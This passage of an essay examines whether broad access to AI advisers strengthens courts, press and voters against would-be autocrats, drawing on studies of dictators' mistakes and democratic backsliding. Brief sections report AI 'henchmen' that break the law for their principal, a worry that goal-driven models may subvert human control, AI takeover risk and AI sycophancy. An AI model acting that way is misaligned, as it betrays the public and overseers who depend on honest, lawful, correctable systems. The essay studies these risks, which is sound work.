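# Does Broad Public Access to AI Advisers Protect Checks on Power or Help Would-Be Autocrats?

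## The question and the two worlds it compares

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person or institution uses to improve their judgment. It forecasts, analyses, explains or recommends, but leaves any action to the user. A president might ask one whether the supreme court would strike down a decree, and a newspaper might ask one why the president issued it. If such advice becomes much better than what human staff can supply, it matters for the checks on power whether both the president and the newspaper have it or only the president does. These checks are the courts, legislatures, elections, newspapers and civic groups that can stop a ruler, or the head of an AI company, from doing whatever they like.

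### Obedient AI and the person it obeys

Suppose engineers build an AI that faithfully does what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants. That AI is only as safe as the principal's aims and judgment, because it will carry out even wicked or foolish orders.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to instructions. An "AI henchman" is a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal on balance. Such an agent can be cautious, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because getting caught would hurt him far more than the time saved would help. They worry most about henchmen in government, because immunity often shields officials from lawsuits and a staff of henchmen might follow unlawful orders that human civil servants would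 refuse.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. AI that does the soldiers' and officials' work would remove that obstacle. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed and to refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. It also wants Claude not to resist legitimate human attempts to correct it or shut it down, which makes the model something like a conscientious objector.

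A commenter in the online discussion of *Claude's new constitution* reports that several acquaintances would rather have models that simply obey orders, an approach they attribute to OpenAI, than models that may refuse. They reason that a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. This is secondhand, informal opinion, but the concern is real, because a model that may overrule the people it works for is dangerous whenever the model is wrong.

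Even if AI should mostly obey, AI advisers could still improve the judgment of the people giving the orders. Lukas Finnveden makes this case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover but many of them underestimate the danger. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. That figure is a personal estimate, but the reasoning behind it applies to any leader who means well and misjudges.

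It fits a would-be autocrat badly. Nearly everyone loses if AI takes over, so nearly everyone has reason to use good advice to prevent it. But someone who wants to gain or keep power free of effective checks doesn't regard the loss of those checks as an error. His errors are things like moving before the army is ready to follow, or picking a fight with a judge whom the public turns out to admire. An honest and accurate adviser would spare him these errors. He would still need human cooperation, but he would know better who would cooperate and what they would want in return.

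An adviser might also improve a leader's aims. Rose Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, suggests that tools which prompt reflection could be extremely consequential if a handful of key decision-makers adopted them. But the person who most needs such a tool can switch it off. A safeguard that works without his consent has to depend on other people, so their judgment starts to matter as much as his. Along these lines, Finnveden suggests in his essay that if AI becomes good enough at working out what is true, it could be essential that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get it at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

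### What the advisers would do

Forethought's *Design sketches* (February 2026) describes three tools for "strategic awareness", roughly an understanding of one's situation and where it may lead.

Forecasting on demand would work like a web search. The user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and the system turns it into several precise questions whose answers will eventually be known. It then looks up how often similar events have happened, searches for further evidence (possibly in the user's private data) and returns probabilities with an explanation. The aim is to match the accuracy of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction. That includes calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Forethought judged existing systems comparable to strong human forecasters but inconsistent in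 their calibration. It added that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. Whether a particular government will defy a particular court seems to be one of those questions.

Scenario planning on tap would help users compare courses of action. The user describes a situation and a proposed move. The system then identifies the main actors and simulates each one's choices, as in a role-playing game, while a "game master" program determines how those choices combine. After hundreds of runs, the system reports the likely outcomes and the points where a small change could have changed the result. This would be useful to both a president who wants to postpone an election and an opposition leader who expects him to try.

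Scenarios are hard to validate. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 before 2030, and a biased game master would contaminate every result. A practitioner who replied to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a short announcement of the sketches, objected that much of the value of scenario planning comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. If the exercise is automated, officials may lose the skill and may consider only the options the computer lists.

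The last of the tools automates open-source intelligence, which means piecing together public records, statements and news reports to find out what someone is really doing. A reader could click on a politician's announcement and get a short report on the likely incentives behind it and the facts it leaves out. The system would compare each news story with a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. Journalists and analysts already do this by hand, but it is slow and expensive, which helps explain why large organisations and state intelligence agencies often know more than the rest of society.

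Cheap automation may or may not narrow that gap. Much of the relevant information is private, and the cases most worth analyzing are often the best hidden. People who know the tools exist will also be more careful about what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that public information alone leaves enough room for improvement to make the tool worth having, but it says it is not confident.

Forethought applies the same caution to all three tools, warning that they could empower bad actors as much as society at large, or more. People could use them to plan schemes that benefit themselves at others' expense. And if more inference compute (the computing power spent when a trained model answers a question) keeps improving the answers, the richest actors could buy the best foresight and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought also expects governments, companies and other organisations to be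 the main users for some time, because the tools may need large computing budgets and a lot of the user's attention. Ordinary people would benefit mostly indirectly, through better news articles or search results. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* similarly says that as AI takes over more research and development, whoever devotes enough compute will be able to build strong versions of the tools quickly.

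On balance, Forethought thinks that developing the tools will do good, and that this is most likely if many people have them, but it says this judgment is worth revisiting. The hope therefore depends heavily on broad distribution, which the expected pattern of early use does not produce by itself.

### The checks, and how leaders remove them

Political scientists divide the checks on a government into horizontal, vertical and diagonal accountability. Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as courts, legislatures and auditors, which can block or investigate the executive. Vertical accountability comes from voters, who can remove the executive at an election. Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society groups, which can inform and mobilise judges, legislators and voters but can't annul a decree or dismiss a minister themselves.

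Backsliding is the step-by-step removal of these checks by leaders who came to office legally. A coup is a sudden, unconstitutional seizure of power, usually by soldiers or other insiders who can use force. The two call for different kinds of judgment. Hadshar relays the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that coups are basically coordination games, in which each participant's best move depends on what they expect the others to do, and these expectations can decide the outcome within hours. Backsliding may take years, and each step can look lawful or minor at the time, so its opponents have to recognise a pattern early enough to act.

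The scholars Hadshar summarises disagree about the order in which checks on power fall. Sato and colleagues put horizontal accountability first, then diagonal, then vertical. Boese and colleagues find that freedom of expression and civil society freedoms usually fall first. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die* (2018), describe leaders capturing the "referees" (courts and law enforcement), then hampering the opposition, then rewriting the rules. The order matters in practice because anyone with only a few good AI advisers to hand out would want to know whether judges or journalists will be attacked first.

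The routes vary too, and Hadshar takes four from Riedl and colleagues. A strong party can capture the legislature, as in India, Turkey and Hungary. A populist president can bypass other institutions by appealing directly to voters, as in Venezuela. Where opposition parties and institutions are weak, the executive can grab power, as in Tunisia and Brazil. Elites can also collude, as in Indonesia and Guatemala. Better-informed voters are more of an obstacle to a leader who needs a majority than to elites who can settle things among themselves. Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately argued one side, so it is more useful as a guide to the scholarship than as evidence about what AI will do.

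Both dangers have been rare in established democracies. In *Extreme power concentration*, a longer survey of how AI could put power in very few hands, Hadshar says that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups. She worries that AI could make both more likely.

### One-sided access, broad access and the baseline

Under one-sided access, the strongest advisers are available only to incumbents, meaning those who already hold executive power or control a leading AI developer. In Hadshar's fictional example, a council of American officials and AI executives is directing the country's AI development by 2032. Only people with direct connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the most advanced tools, and everyone else has limited consumer versions. When the president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the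 computing power behind US AI systems under one company, the council's economic models predict collapse and defeat by China, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest.

In this story, the citizens' advisers are weaker than the council's, and they are also slanted towards the companies that built them. Either problem could occur without the other. A citizen with the strongest model would still get poor advice about its maker if the maker had slanted the model. Strictly, one-sided access means only the gap in quality.

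Under broad access, accountability actors and the public have advisers close in quality to those of incumbents. Accountability actors are the courts, legislators, auditors, journalists, opposition parties, civil society groups and voters when they act to constrain the powerful. "Close" is a matter of degree. A ministry and a local newspaper could use the same model and still get answers of very different quality, because the ministry can add classified files and a thousand times the computing power. So a country where everyone can use the same chatbot may still be well short of broad access.

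A third world, with no AI advisers, serves as the baseline for comparison. It still contains other kinds of AI. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, found that AI creates threats and opportunities in what citizens know, how elections and government operate, and the principles on which democracy rests. All three worlds have automated propaganda and surveillance, and in all three state intelligence agencies have a head start. Nobody can choose the baseline world any longer, because the main public chatbots already had more than 100 million monthly users between them when Summerfield and colleagues wrote.

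### When advice favours defence

We can use these worlds to define exactly what it means for advice to favour one side. Suppose an incumbent president tries to remove checks on his power by packing a court and then postponing an election. His chance of success is *p*(*a*, *d*), where *a* is the quality of his advice and *d* is the quality of the advice available to the defenders resisting him. Both range from 0, for no AI adviser, to 1, for the best there is. The baseline is then *p*(0, 0). One-sided access is *p*(1, 0), or slightly lower if the defenders have weak consumer versions, and broad access is close to *p*(1, 1).

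Advice is defence-favouring if *p*(1, 1) is lower than *p*(0, 0), meaning the attempt is less likely to succeed when both sides have advisers than when neither does. It is offence-favouring if *p*(1, 1) is higher.

Whether broad access beats one-sided access is a separate matter, and there the test is whether *p*(1, 1) is lower than *p*(1, 0). This is a weaker claim. It requires only that, against a president who already has the best adviser, the defenders do better with one of their own than without. Beating the baseline requires more, as a rearrangement makes plain:

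*p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 0) = [*p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0)] − [*p*(1, 0) − *p*(1, 1)]

The first bracket is how much the plan's chance of success rises when only the president has an adviser, and the second is how much it falls when the defenders get advisers too. Advice favours defence only if the fall is larger than the rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% when nobody has an adviser and 30% when only the president does. If broad access lowers it to 20%, broad access is much better than one-sided access, but the plan is still twice as likely to succeed as it was before anyone had an adviser. If broad access lowers it to 5%, the advice favours defence. As long as an adviser does the president no harm, advice that favours defence always makes broad access better than one-sided access, but broad access can be better even when the advice doesn't favour defence.

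The definition holds the attempt fixed because advisers may change which coups are attempted. A good adviser may tell a general that his coup will fail, and the general may then call it off. The coups that went ahead would be the better-planned ones, and a larger share of them might succeed even though the country had become safer.

Even the weaker claim is not true by definition. Broad access gives good advisers to judges and reporters, but also to ambitious colonels and party bosses who would have had none under one-sided access. Some of these colonels and bosses might help the president, and others might plan their own attempts to seize power.

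How much one needs to prove depends on the decision. A legislature deciding whether to buy its researchers the model that the executive already uses needs only the comparison with one-sided access. People who want to speed up the development of advisers, as Forethought does, also need the comparison with the baseline.

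## How better advice helps someone seize or keep power

An adviser can raise would-be autocrats' chances only where bad judgment would otherwise have hurt them. The first bracket in the rearrangement above is the rise in a would-be autocrat's chance of success when he alone has an adviser, so its size depends on how often such people fail through error. Dictators who lost power are a good first group to examine.

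### Autocrats who fell by mistake

Many political scientists explain democratization as something rulers choose. For example, the rich might share power to head off a revolution, or a government might give men the vote because it needs them to fight. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked five such theories against the democratizations since 1800. He found his cases using eight definitions of democratization. Some count any large move towards democracy, such as a rise of six points within three years on a 21-point scale. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half the men can vote. Together they produced 316 episodes. He dropped 46 that matched no identifiable democratic reform (in some, an existing democracy had only become fully sovereign), which left 270.

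For each episode Treisman wrote a synopsis of what happened. He used more than 2,000 sources in all, including histories, memoirs and diplomatic cables. He then judged whether the facts fitted each theory and whether a mistake by the incumbent had contributed, and rated his confidence on a five-point scale. A mistake, for him, is a choice with a lower expected payoff than some other course open to the ruler. If *M* is the mistake, *O* the best feasible option and *C* everything else about the situation, then

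*P*(democratization | *O*, *C*) < *P*(democratization | *M*, *C*)

A ruler who takes a sensible gamble and loses has not made a mistake in this sense. A ruler who steps down to avoid bloodshed has not made one either, because he did not aim to keep power regardless of the consequences.

Mistakes "probably" or "very probably" contributed to between 67% and 85% of democratizations, depending on the definition, with an average of 74%. Between 22% and 39% fitted at least one of the five theories that explain democratization as a deliberate choice. The two groups overlap because some rulers made a mistake first and bargained afterwards. For example, Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, lost a plebiscite and then spent years negotiating protections for the army. Only about 3% of cases involved a ruler who lost power before any reform without having made a clear mistake.

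To check the coding, a research assistant classified 14 randomly chosen episodes using the same sources, without seeing Treisman's results. The assistant and Treisman each attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes, but they agreed less about which mistakes the rulers had made. The assistant found major domestic policy failures in seven episodes and Treisman in two, and they agreed only half the time on whether a ruler had needlessly alienated his civilian allies. Treisman takes this as a sign that his coding was cautious. It is also a reason to treat the figures for particular kinds of mistake as rough. Because both coders read the same sources, the check doesn't test whether historians exaggerate the mistakes of rulers who fell.

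Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) describes how the Greek junta fell in 1974. The junta, led by colonels who had taken power in 1967, sent tanks against student protesters at the Athens Polytechnic in November 1973 and killed at least 34 people. Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis then ousted the junta's leader, fearing that he might liberalise. In July 1974 Ioannidis backed a coup in Cyprus, apparently hoping that union with Greece would make his regime popular. The 1960 settlement for Cyprus ruled out such a union, and Turkey was bound to object. On 19 July an American envoy asked the Greeks what they would offer to restart talks, and Ioannidis left the room after 15 minutes. Turkey invaded the next day. On 21 July Ioannidis's aide told the heads of the armed services to attack Turkey on all fronts, but they refused because they knew their forces were in no state to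 do it. Senior officers soon forced Ioannidis out and recalled a civilian, Konstantinos Karamanlis, to govern.

None of the five theories fits this case. Treisman finds two "very probable" mistakes: provoking Turkey, and then ordering the commanders into a war they thought impossible. He rates the Polytechnic killings only as "maybe" a mistake, because their first effect was to bring a more hardline ruler to power.

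An adviser with access to the army's reports could have warned Ioannidis before he intervened in Cyprus. Turkey's objection to union between Greece and Cyprus was well known, and his own commanders knew the condition of their troops. But Ioannidis might have ignored the warning, since he walked out when the American envoy gave him a last chance to negotiate.

Treisman sorts the mistakes into ten kinds. The shares below are averages across his eight definitions, and they add up to more than 74% because many rulers made several mistakes. He did not ask whether better advice would have prevented these mistakes, so the last column is an inference from his cases.

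| Mistake | Share of democratizations | Example | Would good advice have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding too much | 10% | Sudan, 1964: General Abboud allowed campus debates so that students could let off steam, and soon lost power | Sometimes, but it is hard to foresee how far a reform will run |
| Conceding too little | 13% | France, 1848: King Louis-Philippe refused even a tiny extension of the vote | He had the advice and rejected it |
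| Violence that backfires | 22% | Bangladesh, 1990: the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide protests | Often, if the ruler controls what his forces do |
| Failing to contain or detect opponents | 12% | Several rulers died in plots they had failed to notice | Only with secret information |
| Domestic policy failure | 18% | Haiti: Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country | Often, unless the ruler profits from the policy |
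| Mishandling a vote | 22% | Chile: Pinochet was certain he would win his plebiscite | Yes, given honest polls |
| Splitting civilian allies | 15% | Kenya, 2002: President Moi passed over his party's leading figures for an untested successor | Often, if he cared more about the party than about his favourite |
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay, 1989: General Stroessner groomed a son whom the army distrusted | Partly, because officers hide their discontent |
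| Trusting someone who dismantles the regime | 8% | Spain: Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him | Rarely |
| Foreign policy failure | 17% | Argentina, 1982: General Galtieri assumed Britain would not fight for the Falklands | Often, because much of the evidence is public |

Advice looks most useful where the ruler was wrong about something outsiders could estimate, such as how Britain would respond to an invasion, and much less useful where the answer depended on somebody's private loyalties. The most common kind of mistake, alienating the army, is largely of the second kind.

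### How much of this an adviser could change

The 74% figure is an upper limit on what advice could have prevented, and the true share is probably lower, because avoiding a mistake only improves an incumbent's odds. Treisman concedes that timely compromise might not have saved Louis-Philippe. In half of all the episodes the incumbent made at least two mistakes, so an adviser would often have had to talk him out of more than one.

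A more serious problem is that Treisman looked only at cases where democratization happened, so he can't say how often dictators who stayed in power made similar mistakes. If three quarters of them did over a comparable period, mistakes would not distinguish the rulers who fell from those who survived. Treisman therefore makes no general causal claim, and the evidence that mistakes mattered comes from reasoning about individual cases, such as Greece. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he adds that in poorer countries a dictator's mistakes are more likely to produce another dictator. In such cases, good advice to the first dictator would have changed who ruled but made little difference to accountability.

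Hindsight also makes choices that ended badly look like blunders. Treisman excluded about 7% of the candidate mistakes because avoiding them might have required a different earlier history. He also looked for evidence of error in warnings at the time, policies that rulers quickly reversed, and later confessions (Mikhail Gorbachev, asked in 2011 about his errors in office, listed five). In some cases, the better choice is easy to see. As communist regimes fell across eastern Europe in 1989, Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, let state television broadcast his rally live when he could have waited until it was over, and viewers watched the crowd boo him.

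This answers the charge that Treisman invents alternatives, but his definition of a mistake still makes it hard to draw conclusions about advisers. He judges a choice by the true odds, so a ruler with reasonable beliefs can still be "mistaken". President Suharto of Indonesia handed power to B. J. Habibie, who had never shown much fondness for liberal democracy but whose reforms then undermined the old ruling party and the generals. An adviser working from Habibie's record would probably have approved of him.

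Other rulers had good advice and ignored it. During the 1848 riots, Louis-Philippe asked Adolphe Thiers to form a government. Thiers begged him to let about 0.8% of the population vote instead of 0.5%, but the king refused because he would have lost his majority. His son said he was at an age when a man no longer accepts criticism. In Mali, President Moussa Traoré told ministers who warned him of unrest that they were panicking for nothing.

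An AI might report bad news more candidly than a minister, who may soften it or bring it too late for fear of losing his job. But a ruler can easily replace the AI with a more flattering system. AI systems are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which would have made Louis-Philippe's problem worse.

Finally, Treisman's cases are autocracies that ended, while much of the worry about AI concerns democracies falling. A dictator already has censors and police, but an elected leader who wants to remove checks still has to deal with judges and voters. Treisman says in Asterisk that the same hubris and misjudgments of people occur when democracies break down, though many of the errors he has in mind are made by democratic leaders, who appoint an enemy of the regime or make concessions that embolden one. A would-be autocrat benefits from those errors whether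 or not he has an adviser. Treisman's study is therefore stronger evidence that advice helps rulers keep power than that it helps them seize it.

### The autocrat's information problem

Treisman distinguishes mistakes of calculation, in which a ruler has the facts but reasons badly, from mistakes of information, in which he reasons well from false beliefs. An AI adviser should help prevent mistakes of calculation. Mistakes of information are harder to prevent, because the people who have the facts are afraid to tell the ruler.

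The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a dictator has to punish people, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, and the less he can know about how much support he has. Fear of punishment also gives subordinates a reason to conceal a failed harvest or an angry regiment. Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls it preference falsification when people misstate what they want under social pressure.

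A little algebra shows why cleverer analysis does not cure this. Suppose a share *s* of citizens really support the ruler, and a share *f* of the others pretend to. A poll will then show support of

*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

If 70% of people support a ruler and half of the rest pretend to, a poll shows 85% support. If only 40% support him and three quarters of the rest pretend to, the poll also shows 85%. The ruler is fairly safe in the first case and in serious danger in the second, but an AI adviser couldn't tell from the poll alone which case it was looking at, however much computing power it had. It would need independent evidence about how many people are lying.

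Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, lost the 1990 election after polls had given him a huge lead. According to a reporter whom Treisman quotes, he was calmly writing his acceptance speech when voting closed. People's real opinions can also change quickly once they discover that others share their discontent, so even a poll that was accurate last month may mislead.

A free press can help a ruler by exposing officials who lie to him or neglect their jobs, but it can also lead to a revolt by showing citizens how bad things are. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) model this trade-off in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. In their model, a dictator with plenty of oil has less need of competent bureaucrats, so he can censor more. As the model predicts, they found less media freedom in countries where oil was abundant, especially in the less democratic ones.

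An AI adviser could give a ruler some of the information a free press provides, without the publicity that makes a free press dangerous to him. It could check a governor's claims against tax receipts, satellite images and thousands of local reports, and share the results only with the ruler. This may be the most worrying thing an adviser could do for an established autocrat, because it would remove one of his few selfish reasons to tolerate journalists.

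AI advice helps a ruler only if the data behind it are sound. In *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that machine learning may make autocrats' information worse. People who expect punishment censor themselves, which distorts the data about them. A system trained on those data reproduces the distortion but appears objective. The ruler acts on its output, people adapt to what he does, and the system is then trained on their changed behaviour. Democracies have feedback problems too, but a hostile press or a lost election can interrupt them.

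Farrell, Newman and Wallace wrote before the current generation of chatbots, which are trained on text from many countries. That weakens their argument for some questions but not others. A model trained on British newspapers could give a ruler like Galtieri a good deal of information about Britain. It would have very little information about what his own colonels say to each other in private unless his security services recorded them, and the colonels would soon learn to be careful in private too.

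The information problem also gets worse as a leader removes checks. A newly elected president who wants to remove them can still read honest polls and a hostile press. If he silences his critics, he starts to lose both. An adviser would therefore have better information early in backsliding, when the president still has most of the checks to remove.

### Four routes and the judgment each demands

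Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compare 15 countries along the four routes listed in the previous section. The cases show what a backsliding leader has to judge, but they can't show how often such a leader fails through error, because the researchers chose countries that would illustrate the routes and the different outcomes.

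In legislative capture, the most common route, a leader with a disciplined party already has the votes. He has to judge how far he can go before his opponents agree that democracy is in danger. Riedl and colleagues find that opposition coalitions form more slowly when this danger is in doubt, as it may be when early changes to parliamentary procedure look harmless or a single bill mixes good measures with bad ones. Leaders still misjudge how far they can go. When people protested an election that Moldova's Communist-led government claimed to have won, the government responded with violence, which set off a process that ended with its loss of power. The governments of India and Turkey also suppressed protests violently but survived, which Riedl and colleagues connect with their control of strong state apparatuses. An AI adviser could estimate how strong a leader's state apparatus is but could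 not provide that strength.

In a plebiscitary override, a popular president without a legislative majority appeals directly to voters, so he needs to know what they will support and who will turn out. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, when his party and its allies held about a third of the seats. A referendum led to a special assembly and a new constitution, and his side won a majority in the elections that followed. In 2007 he asked voters to let presidents stand for re-election indefinitely and lost. Students had campaigned hard against him, and he had forgotten to offer the same right to mayors and governors, so his own local leaders had little reason to bring out their voters. Two years later he included mayors and governors in the proposal and won.

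Of all these errors, this is perhaps the easiest to imagine an AI catching, because an adviser only had to read the proposal and ask what each ally would gain. The mistake set Chávez back two years. Whether an AI could also have persuaded the voters is a separate question. Rafael Correa had taken the same route in Ecuador, but his successor and former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, used referendums to undo many of his changes and opened corruption investigations into him. Correa's error resembles Franco's choice of Juan Carlos, and it is just as hard to see how an adviser would have known what the successor would do.

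An executive power grab depends on whether soldiers, officials and judges will cooperate, which makes it a coordination game, much like a coup. When Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, closed parliament in 2021, he had the army's support from the start. Judges ruled against some of his actions, but he ignored them because nobody could enforce the rulings. The opposition was divided, and much of the public had given up on politicians. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro had no legislative majority and did not control the appointment of judges, who also ran the elections. When he lost in 2022 and refused to accept it, many in his own party accepted the result, having just won offices in the same election, and one faction of the army resisted plans for a coup. Better advice could not have put Bolsonaro in Saied's position, though it might have helped him realize sooner that he wasn't in it.

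Elite collusion, in which politicians make deals to share power and protect one another, requires different judgments. A leader has to guess which partners will keep their word and how much the public will tolerate. In Nicaragua, such deals allowed Ortega to return to the presidency in 2007, and he then moved towards autocracy. In Guatemala, collusion eventually provoked widespread resistance and an electoral defeat. Because the partners bargain in private, an adviser would have little information beyond what its user already knows.

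In practice, leaders mix these routes. Saied turned to a referendum after his power grab, and Chávez used his new legislative majority. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) raises the possibility that leaders who meet resistance in one arena, such as the legislature, shift to another, such as a referendum or a violent crackdown. An adviser that recognised a blocked route early would help a leader switch sooner, leaving the opposition less of the time it often needs to organise.

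### Which checks fall first

Scholars disagree about which checks on power leaders weaken first. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) examined all 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. It compared 31 indicators pair by pair and found that horizontal accountability usually declines first, followed by diagonal and then vertical accountability. Sato and colleagues' revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022.

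Levitsky and Ziblatt's order is close to this one, but the rival order, which Hadshar takes from Boese and colleagues, also has support. Sato and colleagues themselves cite a comparison by Hellmeier and colleagues of the eight countries that declined most between 2010 and 2020, which found that governments typically targeted the media, academic freedom and civil society first.

The accounts may disagree partly because they cover different countries. Eight severe recent cases may differ from 69 spread over more than a century. Sato and colleagues also find that in countries with long experience of democracy, indicators for the media and civil society tend to decline early, so there may be no single order. The accounts agree more about the end of the process. All of them put the main damage to elections or the constitutional rules late, except Boese and colleagues' finding, which concerns only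 the beginning.

Sato and colleagues found few differences in the order in which institutions weakened between episodes that ended in democratic breakdown and those that didn't. However, breakdown typically followed when the early losses included oversight of the executive, the legislature's power to investigate or the independence of the body that runs elections.

The order in which a leader attacks checks on his power also affects how well informed he is. *Effective Strategies* finds that widespread attacks on civil liberties are the most likely to bring people into the streets, and by the reasoning of Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, they also deprive the leader of honest reporting. A leader who takes control of the courts and auditors first can still learn from newspapers and polls for a while. During that time, his AI adviser would be working from some of the best information he will ever have,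 and judges could no longer annul what he does with it.

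## How better judgment helps courts, journalists, legislators and voters

Giving AI advisers to courts, journalists, legislators and voters lowers a would-be autocrat's chance of success only if it changes what those groups do. A judge who fully understands a power grab but does nothing about it doesn't hinder it. For a response to be effective, someone has to notice the act, understand its purpose, foresee where it leads, decide to respond, and have the means to do so.

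### A clause on page 60

An invented example shows how much the steps differ. Suppose a country's election commission has seven members, and parliament can fill a vacancy only by a two-thirds vote, so the governing party needs some opposition support. The government introduces a 90-page bill on public administration. A clause on page 60 lets the speaker appoint an acting member with full voting rights to any body listed in an annex if parliament leaves a vacancy there open for 30 days. The annex includes the election commission.

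Hardly anyone will notice the clause, because it doesn't mention elections and few reporters read annexes. An AI adviser could read every bill on the day the government publishes it, compare it with existing law and flag changes like this one.

The clause's purpose is harder to work out, because it may only be meant to stop vacancies from holding up a commission's work. An adviser could look up how long past vacancies lasted. If none lasted more than three weeks, the clause solves a problem the country hasn't had, which is grounds for suspicion. Any proof of the motive is probably in private messages that the adviser can't read.

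Foreseeing the outcome here mostly requires counting votes. The commission has seven members and decides where to put polling stations and who may stand for election. Suppose three members' terms end before the next election, and one of the remaining four is a reliable ally of the governing party. If the party rejects every compromise candidate for 30 days, the speaker fills the three seats and the party has four of the seven votes. A person who suspected nothing would have no reason to work this out, but an AI adviser could do it in seconds.

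Someone then has to decide to respond. A legislator from the governing party may understand exactly what the clause would lead to but expect that voting against it will end his career. An AI adviser might estimate that risk more accurately, and might even show him that it is smaller than he fears, but it can't make him care more about the commission than about his seat.

Finally, people who want to respond need the means. An opposition with 40% of the seats can't defeat an ordinary bill, however well it understands the bill. A court may be able to annul the clause, but only if somebody entitled to sue does so and the constitution protects the commission.

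The chance that someone stops the clause is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on success at the steps before it:

*P*(stopped) = *p*(notice) × *p*(understand) × *p*(foresee) × *p*(decide) × *p*(means)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first three are 50% each and the last two 40% each. The clause then has a 2% chance of being stopped. If advisers raise the first three to 90% each, the chance rises to about 12%. But even perfect advisers couldn't raise it above 16% without changing what people decide or are able to do.

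Different defenders get stuck at different steps:

| Defender | Where an adviser helps most | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Noticing the clause and working out who gains from it | Access to insiders, and the lack of any power beyond publishing |
| Judge | Understanding how the clause interacts with other laws, and foreseeing its effects | The need to wait for a lawsuit, and dependence on others to enforce the ruling |
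| Legislator | Noticing the clause before the vote | Party discipline and the number of votes |
| Opposition party | Foreseeing the loss of the commission and choosing whether to bargain, sue or campaign | Its number of seats, and voters' suspicion that it is complaining out of self-interest |
| Voter | Understanding a complaint that someone else has raised | Loyalty to a party, and having one vote at the next election |

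These people can divide the five steps among them. A journalist responds by publishing, which lets an opposition lawyer notice the clause and take it to a judge. An adviser that improves only the journalist's work can therefore help everyone who relies on it. But if one of them fails to act, as a court that the governing party already controls might, good work by all the others can be wasted.

### Hadshar's optimistic case

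Hadshar argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a legislative majority or a referendum for concentrating power, unless concentrated power really was in the majority's interest. That would block two of the routes to backsliding described in the previous section. Better public understanding would also strengthen courts and legislatures, because they respond to public opinion. Judges would be more likely to stand up to an executive if everyone could see that it was seeking power. The US Congress would be more likely to vote itself a bigger budget if everyone could see that they would benefit.

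Hadshar doesn't think everyone needs to be better informed for checks on power to benefit. Tools that trace where a claim came from, or track how reliable a source has been, do most of their good when many people use and trust them. But automated open-source intelligence could help even if journalists were the only people who had it, and better tools could give more weight to the advice and political influence of lawyers, economists and academics. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that narrower groups are probably more important checks on power than the public as a whole. She suggested thinking about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in 10 or 20 years.

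Hadshar deliberately makes only the optimistic case in her note, but she grants two exceptions. An executive may be so powerful that it can simply present people with something it has already done, or it may collude with powerful private actors against the public interest.

How much an adviser helps a voter depends heavily on her starting condition. Understanding her interests correctly covers the first three steps of a check, and an adviser supplies only some of what she needs to complete them. She also has to ask the right question, believe the answer and connect it to her vote. Researchers have tested how often voters do this with simpler kinds of information.

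### Audits of Brazilian mayors

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities spent federal money. It held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit, from those with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, going through the accounts and checking that public works existed. The government then posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

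Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the timing of the lotteries as an experiment. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors were eligible for re-election in October 2004. The audit came before the election in 205 of them and after it in 168. The later group shows how voters treated equally corrupt mayors without seeing the audits.

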